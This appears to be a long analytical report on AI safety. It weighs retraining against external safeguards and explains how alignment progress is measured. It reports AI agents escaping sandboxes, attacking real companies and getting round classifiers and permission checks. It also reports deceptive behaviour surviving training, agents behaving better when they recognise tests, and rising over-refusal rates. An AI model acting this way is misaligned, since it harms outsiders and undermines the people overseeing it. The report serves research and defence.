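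A reworded version of an old attack earns almost nothing. After training on the resulting attacks, the small models followed less than 0.5% of ready-made injections on average. Attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, had reported a similar but much larger gap between fixed and adapted attacks.

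### Side effects of a successful fix

The fine-tuned Llama agents were among the hardest to hijack, but they completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as before fine-tuning. An agent that stops whenever it reads something suspicious will resist many attacks, but it will also leave many users' tasks unfinished. PIPETTE reduces this problem by training the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and by giving it feedback on individual parts of its output instead of one score for the whole task. After this training, Qwen completed 64.9% of harmless tasks, slightly more than before.

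OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red didn't reduce its normal abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. The September tests of GPT-6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, had mixed results. On the most dangerous biology requests, 99.8% of its responses were safe, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it wrongly refused 3.6% of harmless biology requests, up from 1.1%. In cybersecurity conversations taken from real use, the share of safe responses fell from 98.3% to 95.7%. OpenAI calls these changes modest and relies on other safeguards to catch some of the unsafe answers. Nobody outside the company can tell which change in training caused the differences.

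Retraining can also miss behaviour that the tests don't trigger. Großmann cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The experiment shows that training may fail to remove such a flaw. It doesn't show how often ordinary models have one, because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

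### The argument that alignment can't be solved

Großmann argues more broadly against relying on training. People disagree about what AI should be aligned with, and their values change. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a model will meet it in every situation. Individually aligned models can still cause harm together, or through their effects on institutions.

The second claim bears most directly on retraining. Training uses a limited number of examples and scores that only approximate what people want. If developers optimise such a score too hard, the model's real behaviour can get worse even as the score improves. Checking the finished model can't catch every failure either, because whether a sufficiently general system will always behave as required is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer the question correctly in every case. Some failures will therefore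 remain, and even rare ones can happen many times in a product that people use millions of times.

Großmann's weakest premise is that a problem counts as solved only if the solution comes with a general guarantee. Großmann concedes that the mathematical results concern worst cases, that narrow alignment problems may be solvable, and that many applications don't need perfect behaviour. Similar limits apply to ordinary software, yet programmers still prove particular programs correct. Großmann replies that rare failures accumulate, as the arithmetic for GPT-6 Sol also shows. But by the same arithmetic, reducing Sol's failure rate to Astra's would prevent more than nine in ten successful attacks.

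Großmann makes a similar case against monitors and filters, so the argument doesn't favour external safeguards over training. It is more persuasive as a reason not to rely on any single repair. Großmann still considers alignment an important way to control risk.

### Why vendors retrain late or not at all

A fix in the weights usually has to wait for the next round of training, which is why the goblin instruction was added to Codex's prompt as a stopgap. Each new model also needs testing. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them, and then initially restricts their use. If a successor is only a few months away, the vendor may reasonably leave the old model unchanged and use a filter to manage the flaw.

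Some repairs are faster. Atlas launched in October 2025, and users had a retrained agent by late December. But OpenAI already had an automated attacker by then, and the repair addressed only one type of attack on one product.

Cost is another reason. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI can spread that expense over several models and many millions of users, but a small developer can't. A company that builds on another vendor's model usually can't retrain it and has to rely on external safeguards.

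Retraining can also break something else. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was a round of training. A vendor can switch off a faulty filter and keep everything else, but rolling back a retrained model also removes its improvements. Companies that have built products around a model's behavior may dislike even a good change, because they have to test those products again.

Sometimes the vendor wants to keep the capability. Anthropic kept the hacking skills in the weights shared by Fable and Mythos so that approved defenders could use those skills. OpenAI lets eligible users of its Daybreak programme run GPT-6 Sol and Luna with fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. Großmann cites a game-theoretic model by Mattsson and colleagues in which an AI can't distinguish honest users from malicious ones, so any advice that fully helps the honest user also helps the malicious one.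 Training can't resolve this any better than a classifier can, so the vendor has to rely on account rules.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Refusal training discourages a model from using dangerous knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep a model from acquiring that knowledge. The developer searches the training data for terms linked to a dangerous subject, uses a classifier to find and remove the dangerous documents among the matches, and trains a new model on the rest. Filtering can't repair an existing model, because that model has already learned from the unfiltered data.

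Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the method in 2025 on models with 6.9 billion weights, removing material relevant to biological weapons from the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models that had only received safety training afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might look it up.

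Filtering training data works best for specialised knowledge that few users need. It is harder to apply to hacking, where defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. It also does little about a tendency such as following instructions in a stranger's email, since no particular set of documents teaches it. OpenAI says its alignment work on Astra included the composition of the pretraining data, but does not say what it added or removed.

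### Open-weight models

Only changes to the weights go wherever the model goes. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers.

| Protection | Is it in a downloaded copy? | How the person running the copy could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training, including resistance to injections | Yes | Further training |
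| Gaps in knowledge from filtered data | Yes | Much more training on dangerous material, or supplying it in the prompt |
| System prompt, permissions and sandbox | Only if that person adds them | Change the software |
| Classifier | Only if that person installs one | Switch it off |
| Vendor's monitoring and account rules | No | Nothing to remove |

Safety training is the easier of the first two to undo. Großmann cites research by Dev and colleagues, who found that removing it from open-weight models was relatively easy compared with increasing the models' biological capabilities. A developer who plans to release weights therefore needs to test what the model can do after someone has tried to undo its safety training. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had filtered some dangerous material out of their pretraining data, then trained a version to be as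 dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The fact that others can undo the training matters more when the person running the model wants the harm. If Dana's assistant ran on an open-weight model, neither she nor its developer would have reason to remove its resistance to injections, so the training would protect her even if the developer never thought to add a filter. But the departing employee who wants to misuse a model could download a copy and train away its refusals.

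Open weights also help the stranger who emails Dana. The stranger could practice attacks on an identical copy of the model for as long as necessary and read its reasoning after each one, an advantage that OpenAI kept for its own attacker when it hardened Atlas. If the developer then retrained the model to resist those attacks, the new version would protect only the people who installed it, because nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw Fable from every user in one evening.

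## What external safeguards do to measures of alignment progress

Retraining changes how often a model attempts something unsafe, and external safeguards change how often those attempts succeed. People outside the company usually see only the combined result. If a product causes less harm this year than last, the model or the safeguards may have improved, or one may have improved enough to outweigh a decline in the other.

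### Two products with the same score

For any unsafe action, the attempt rate is the share of test cases in which the model tries it. The block rate is the share of those attempts that external safeguards stop. The effect rate is the share of cases in which the action succeeds:

effect rate = attempt rate × (1 − block rate)

Two invented products show how much the effect rate can conceal.

| | Product A | Product B |
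|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 2% | 50% |
| Block rate | 50% | 98% |
| Effect rate | 1% | 1% |
| Effect rate if the block rate drops by two points | 1.04% | 2% |
| Effect rate with no safeguards | 2% | 50% |

Customers who use either product as the vendor ships it face the same risk today, and if B's safeguards are reliable, they have little reason to care how often the model attempts harm. But B depends on its safeguards far more than A does, so a two-point drop in their effectiveness doubles the harm from B and hardly affects A. A developer who buys B's model without the filters gets an agent that attempts harm half the time.

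The formula also shows how much of an improvement came from the model and how much from the safeguards. Suppose the attempt rate falls from 10% to 8% between versions, and the share of attempts that get through falls from 20% to 5%. The effect rate then falls fivefold, from 2% to 0.4%. The model contributed a factor of 1.25 and the safeguards a factor of 4. A chart of the effect rate alone would look like rapid progress in alignment, though most of the improvement came from the safeguards.

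### Attempts and effects in a simulated bank

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) set out to measure attempts and effects separately. They built a simulated bank in which an agent may transfer at most $1,000 at a time and may not split a larger sum to get round the limit. No attacker was involved. Some requests were plain, while others called the transfer an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, cited an administrator's authority or described an emergency.

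Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Mistral 7B, handled the requests in three settings. In one, they could only answer in text. In another, they had a transfer tool, and the bank blocked forbidden transfers. In the last, they had the same tool, and the bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through.

Llama never broke the rule in its text answers. When it had the tool and the request needed arithmetic, it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases with the bank blocking such transfers. The reported effect rate, from the runs without blocking, was 41%. Llama's violation rate with the tool was 63% even on plain requests.

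The 41% comes from runs in which the bank blocked nothing, so putting 82% and 41% into the formula doesn't show that the safeguards blocked half the attempts. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to constraints on execution and enforcement by the environment, which is hard to reconcile with the bank blocking nothing.

The paper's totals suggest that the halving comes from how the rate was calculated. Each setting had 50 runs, so rates of 82% and 41% would average about 62%, but the overall violation rate for the two settings with tools was also 82%. The figures fit if Llama broke the rule in 41 of 50 runs in each setting, which makes 82 violations in 100 runs, of which 41 went through. On this reading, Llama broke the rule just as often whether or not the bank was blocking, and the 41% comes from dividing 41 by 100 instead of 50.

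The experiment is still useful because it shows how blocking can hide a model's unsafe behavior. If a bank stops every forbidden transfer, the effect rate is zero, and its records of completed transfers would make Llama's agent look perfectly safe even though the model was trying to break the rule in four out of five cases. A test of the model's text answers would have missed the problem too. But the experiment covers only one task and two models that are old by 2026 standards, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

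### One alignment result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards. At launch, Anthropic published a single alignment result. It reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, and expected Fable 5's level to be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is sound if alignment means how the model itself tends to behave.

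Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products describes the automated audit that produced the result. In about 2,900 sessions, one AI model probed Mythos 5 in simulated situations, such as a request for help with fraud or a chance to deceive a user, and another model scored Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic notes that the scores depend on the situations it included, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.

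Without additional safeguards, Anthropic's newer model was somewhat more likely than the older one to help with malicious requests, but the newer public product was much harder to misuse. Anthropic tested the models as coding agents on 61 malicious requests, such as creating malware, and repeated each request ten times without additional safeguards. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of them and Opus 4.8 refused 95.24%, so the newer model complied about twice as often. Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to make the finished products carry out short hacking tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could start again when blocked. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5, the newer public product.

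Each of these figures is evidence of something different.

| Result | What Anthropic tested | What the result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour similar to Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 without product safeguards | The tendencies of the weights, and so of both products |
| 90.25% of malicious coding requests refused | Mythos 5 with the coding agent's system prompt | The model's own refusals under that prompt |
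| 407 of 410 runs of an exploit-writing test flagged | Fable 5's cyber classifiers | How well the filter recognises hacking when nobody disguises it |
| 5% of hacking tasks completed | Fable 5 with its classifiers | The product's resistance to one automated attacker |

The last figure would change with a different attacker. Within a few hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, the institute sometimes obtained several steps of an attack.

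A system prompt can have an equally large effect. Anthropic also simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and measured how often the model responded appropriately throughout.

| Model | Without a system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |

Claude appears to be getting better at these conversations if you look only at the right-hand column, but the models are in the opposite order in the left-hand column. The margins of error there are too wide to show that the newer models are worse, but the results give no reason to think the improvement on Claude.ai came from the weights.

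Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker than its predecessors. For example, it more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, an approach that clinicians dispute. Anthropic rewrote the Claude.ai prompt to discourage these suggestions, and they became less frequent. The prompt had less effect on the model's tendency to validate self-harm as a way of coping, which Anthropic may address in later training. Companies that build on the model get the behavior shown in the left-hand column unless they write similar instructions themselves.

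### The dispute over whether safety belongs to the model

Measuring the model alone may seem pointless if a prompt or filter can change the outcome this much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

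Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to lure them to a malicious web page. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. All the malicious content is on the page, which the model never receives, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation raises a similar problem, because someone can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later.

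Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. Email scanners already catch phishing, whoever wrote the message. Vendors can also review accounts afterwards. This is easier than judging requests one at a time, because an analyst can look at hundreds together and sometimes at the resulting attack. They also think testers should stop asking whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and instead use their tests as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

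They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whoever requests it, so training a model to refuse makes sense. They also say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents, prompt injection and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill and care. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that their field traditionally assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this downstream safety. Work on frontier AI usually concerns upstream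 safety, such as whether a model could evade human control, whatever it is used for.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for many cases of misuse. The weights that Fable and Mythos share cannot establish who is asking for an exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a model could be certain not to help bioterrorists only if it refused all bioengineering requests. Anthropic's original biology filter for Fable 5 came close to blocking all such requests, though the company could narrow it later.

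The argument is weaker when the request itself reveals the harm. A request for malware, for example, gives the model enough information to refuse. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 refused such requests at different rates under the same instructions, so the difference comes from the models.

It is weaker still when the model misbehaves on its own. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a written rule against destructive actions, so it did not lack the relevant context. A model that follows such rules more often is safer in every product that uses it. OpenAI's decoy test also compared models rather than products. GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the forbidden target in that test, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

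The damage still depends on context, so a low attempt rate can't establish that a product is safe. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't make the attempt rate meaningless, and they say that aligning models is useful.

### The same weights in different scaffolds

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a paper from May 2026, express the point as a function:

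B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the product in use, M is the model's weights, S is the scaffold, including the prompt, memory and tools, and C is the context, such as who the users are and who oversees the work. In their example, two hospitals use identical weights to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before recommending anything. A test of the weights alone can't distinguish the two products, although one is much safer for patients.

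Conversely, someone who observes only B can't work out M, because many combinations of model and scaffold would produce the same behaviour. Products A and B, for example, share an effect rate of 1%.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three frontier models in each of four scaffolds, ranging from a plain chatbot to a prompt that explicitly told the model to help users check its answers. They collected 180 transcripts, an average of 15 for each combination. Two coders who didn't know which scaffold had produced a transcript scored how well the answer helped the user verify it, for instance by stating its assumptions and uncertainties. The most explicit prompt raised one model's score to the top of the scale and made no measurable difference to another's.

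A vendor therefore can't assume that a scaffold will help the next model as much as it helped the last one. The experiment was small and measured help with checking answers, not harm. But OpenAI saw a similar difference between models, as its confirmation policy removed more than half of Sol's unintended outcomes and few of Astra's. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection in web browsers show the pattern more clearly. Its system card reports the success rate of the injections that the model saw.

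| Model, with extended reasoning | No safeguards | Safeguards then in use | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |

The safeguards then in use prevented about 98% of the successful attacks on Opus 4.8, 78% of those on Mythos 5 and 66% of those on Mythos Preview. The block rate therefore depends on the model as well as the safeguard, partly because different attacks work on different models. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 under those safeguards would have made the product 13 times easier to attack, even though the newer model was slightly harder to attack without safeguards.

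The right-hand column shows almost none of the difference between models. Both Mythos models score zero, although without protection Mythos 5 followed five times as many injections as the other. Zero successes in at most 1,290 attempts is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2%. Anthropic gives no separate result for attackers who had adapted to the updated safeguards.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing single alignment scores with alignment profiles, which state the level at which someone collected each piece of evidence. They distinguish four levels:

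- the model, meaning what training put into the weights
- the response, meaning its outputs for fixed inputs
- the interaction, meaning how it behaves over a conversation with a user
- the deployment, meaning how the whole system works in an organisation with its own rules and oversight

Most current benchmarks measure responses. None of the 16 that the researchers examined scored whether an answer helped the user check it.

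A profile would stop a vendor from presenting a good response score as evidence about a hospital. But it would be harder to read than a single number, and a vendor could still advertise its most flattering row. The row for the model is also difficult to measure because weights do nothing without an input, so every test needs at least a minimal scaffold. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore also call for fixed scaffolds, so that testers can compare models under the same conditions. Their own experiment shows that a fixed scaffold still won't suit every model equally.

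### What system cards disclose

Anthropic's recent system cards already contain part of such a profile. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states in each section which of the two products Anthropic tested. It gives results for tests of harmful requests with and without the Claude.ai prompt. Anthropic used only Mythos 5 for tests of agents, because testing Fable 5 would have mixed the model's responses with those of its safeguards. One outside company tested Fable 5 on running a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic notes that no request in that test went to the fallback model, so the results describe the underlying weights.

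The product names don't always show which safeguards were on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. A test can also include a system prompt but leave out the classifiers, as the one on malicious coding requests did, so readers need to know whether each safeguard was on.

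Comparing versions is harder when the tests change between cards. For the June card, Anthropic rewrote its test requests about violence and replaced the model that graded the coding agent's answers. It warns that scores for older models may therefore differ from those in earlier cards. Readers can compare models within one card, but figures from several cards don't form a reliable trend.

Even a fair comparison shows only that the weights changed, not why. Both cards describe training in general terms, such as public internet data, filtering, and later training meant to align Claude's behaviour with Anthropic's stated values, but neither links a particular change in training to a particular score. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment tests share no detailed scenarios with its training. This makes it less likely that the model merely learned the test, but several changes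 in training could still explain any improvement.

The summary ratings are an even worse measure of the model. Between June and September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Yet the automated audit found less misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5. Read alone, the rating would suggest that the model had got worse, and the audit that there was less to worry about.

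OpenAI also ran many of its tests of Astra, and its September tests of GPT-6 Sol, without production safeguards. The results are more informative about alignment than scores for the finished product, but they usually look worse, so vendors that publish them deserve some credit.

### Behaviour in tests and in real use

An attempt rate measured in a test without safeguards may still differ from the rate in real use. Hsu and Arnesen studied tests at OpenAI in which agents behaved worse than in similar real work, and tests like these would exaggerate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. For measuring progress, the size of this gap matters less than whether it stays the same across versions. The tests still show the trend correctly if every version behaves twice as badly in them as in real use, but the trend may be wrong if newer versions recognise tests more easily and behave differently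 when they do.

A small experiment by peralice shows how large this error could be. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut about 40% less often than Fable 5.1 when the instructions didn't mention a benchmark, and 87% less often when a line in them did.

Models are also getting better at telling real usage data from artificial copies when asked. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 did so correctly 84% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 makes the distinction unprompted. The institute found that it almost never mentioned being tested, although a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

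One way to narrow the gap is to build tests from real work. For the June card, Anthropic collected records of sessions in which its staff's coding agents had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each record just before the destructive step and let several models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to have wider effects, for example on shared databases instead of local code.

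The method has its own biases. Models are more likely to repeat a destructive action when the record is one of their own, so Anthropic averaged over records from several models. Another model simulated most of the tools' responses. Because every record had already led to trouble once, researchers can use the results to rank models but not to estimate how often trouble occurs.

Monitoring real use can help estimate how often a model bypasses safeguards. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1's use inside the company and found cases where it got round safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or started other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but a long task can involve hundreds of outputs. If the rate were 0.01% and each output independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 outputs would include such a case. The count also omits any cases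 the monitor missed.

### Figures that would make progress visible

To show that a model has improved, and not only the product around it, a vendor would have to publish several figures together:

- the attempt rates of the old and new weights on the same cases, with the same minimal scaffold and grader and no product safeguards
- the effect rates of both sets of weights with both the old and the new safeguards
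- the false positive rate beside every block rate, since a filter that stops everything blocks 100% of attempts
- the number of cases, the margin of error, and the results against attackers who adapt to the safeguards
- how closely the test resembles material the vendor used in training
- the number of attempts in real use, including those the safeguards blocked

Anthropic's browser results nearly cover the first two items, since they include several models with and without two generations of safeguards. Few other published results come close.

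Attributing an improvement to a particular training method takes more work. The vendor would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that method, which is very expensive for the largest models. OpenAI ran a cheaper test by comparing a small model, GPT-5-Mini, before and after training on OpenAI's dataset for ranking instructions. Such a result is good evidence that the method works, but the effect may be larger or smaller in a model the size of Astra.

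Attempts in real use should be easier to count. A safeguard has to detect an attempt before it can block it, so the vendor can already record those cases. To estimate the number of unblocked attempts, the vendor could have people review a random sample of the actions its safeguards allowed. Harmful actions are rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one in 10,000 allowed actions were a missed attempt, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

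## Whether external safeguards hold as agents work more on their own

Suppose an unsafe action gets past every safeguard once in 10,000 steps. An assistant that takes twenty steps a day will go more than a year between failures on average, while an agent that takes 10,000 steps on a single job will average one failure per job. If *q* is the probability of such a failure at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is:

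1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Failures per step (*q*) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A job ten times as long carries the same risk only if *q*, the effect rate per step, is ten times smaller. The vendor can reduce *q* by making the model attempt fewer unsafe actions or by making the safeguards stop more of them. If an agent attempts something unsafe once in 1,000 steps and the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, *q* is 1 in 10,000.

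Agents already work long enough for this to matter. In the incidents examined in Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human taking a turn. If an agent took one action a minute, that would be 600 to about 2,000 actions, and a *q* of 1 in 10,000 would give a 6% to 18% chance of a failure. These were hacking exercises, so most office jobs are probably shorter. But on one set of hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the length of task models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. If the number of steps grows at a similar pace, *q* has to halve every few months to keep the risk per job the same.

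### Retries and shared gaps

The formula treats each step as independent, but an agent that is blocked often tries again. AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Retries can make a check with a high block rate much less effective. If a check stops 95% of attempts, an agent that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. The chance is higher if the agent learns from each refusal. Claude Code's auto mode limits retries by handing control back to the user after three blocks in a row, which would cut the chance in this example to 14%.

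One flaw can also let many agents out if their sandboxes are identical. If 1,000 agents run in separate sandboxes, each sandbox might have a 1% chance of having a flaw. If the flaws are independent, about ten agents could get out. If the sandboxes are identical, there is a 99% chance that no agent can get out and a 1% chance that all 1,000 can. The average is the same, but the worst case is far more serious, especially if the agents can tell each other about the flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes something close to this at OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the same unsanctioned channel within one week.

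Layers of protection can also share a weakness. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of unsafe actions will together miss only 1 in 10,000 if their misses are unrelated, but 1 in 100 if they miss the same actions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. Every technique might fail under some conditions, and defence-in-depth helps only to the extent that those conditions differ.

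### The breaches of summer 2026

Three organisations reported between July and September 2026 that agents had acted against outsiders during hacking tests. In each case the agents were trying to solve an exercise, and nobody had told them to attack anyone real.

The largest case was at OpenAI, which in July was testing several models in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents got past those barriers and broke into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and got login details for its messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and took full control of one of OpenAI's research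 clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the breach to its models on 20 July. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the first security response in early July did not understand the extent of this activity. They had the affected service rebuilt and restarted the tests, and the agents soon found new ways to communicate.

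OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test records. It found three incidents, and another search in August found a fourth. A partner company had built all the tests. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

| Model | What happened outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious code in a public software library. 15 systems installed the code, and the model reached a security company's database |
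| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Unreleased research model | It broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task |

The three incidents from the first search involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the records. A test of a few hundred runs could easily miss incidents that rare. The six runs were not independent, since Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That search used automated filters, and Claude itself reviewed what they flagged, so METR's planned independent investigation will be a useful check.

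AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The activity had begun three days earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery and has found no real-world harm.

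Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), a far higher rate than Anthropic found in its own records. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

### What the missing safeguards might have stopped

All three organisations ran the tests without many of the safeguards that surround the released products, to measure what the models could do. The breaches therefore don't show that those safeguards fail. AISI's agents used access they had been given and did not try to break out of their sandbox. Anthropic's partner had left the way out open. Only OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, using previously unknown flaws in supporting software.

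OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking exercises. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt. Neither changes the weights, so the improvement comes from outside the model. OpenAI also says its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

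Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on the records of its three main incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning afterwards caught two. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the same bad reasoning can cause both the model and its monitor to fail, the two layers provide less protection than they appear to.

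These results are encouraging, but they come from replaying known incidents. OpenAI says it used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved, so catching that behaviour again is a fairly easy test. As with Siren, a replay also can't show what an agent would have tried after being blocked.

Good product safeguards also leave a gap, because they protect customers but not everyone a developer's tests might affect. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. Anthropic admits that in these tests it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment.

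### Misconfigured tests or reckless models

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. By its account, Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. This explanation is credible because the prompts said there was no internet access and didn't state which systems were off limits, and one fictional target shared its name with a real company. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had sealed the environments properly.

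Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's test had 898 exercises, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another while attacking Hugging Face. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. But AISI says other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

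In September Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation, which had treated the models' written statements about a simulation as evidence of what they believed. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims from those statements. It blames two faults in the models as well as the misconfiguration: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

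The best evidence for this comes from resampling. Anthropic edited the original record to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted Mythos 5 from points in that record. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the model was able to interpret the clues.

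The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped on its own when it realised its mistake, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns, so stopping the first time may have been luck. Clearer instructions might have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, but Mythos 5 needed better training or a sealed sandbox.

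Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI reached a similar view of Mythos 5 in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They reran the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

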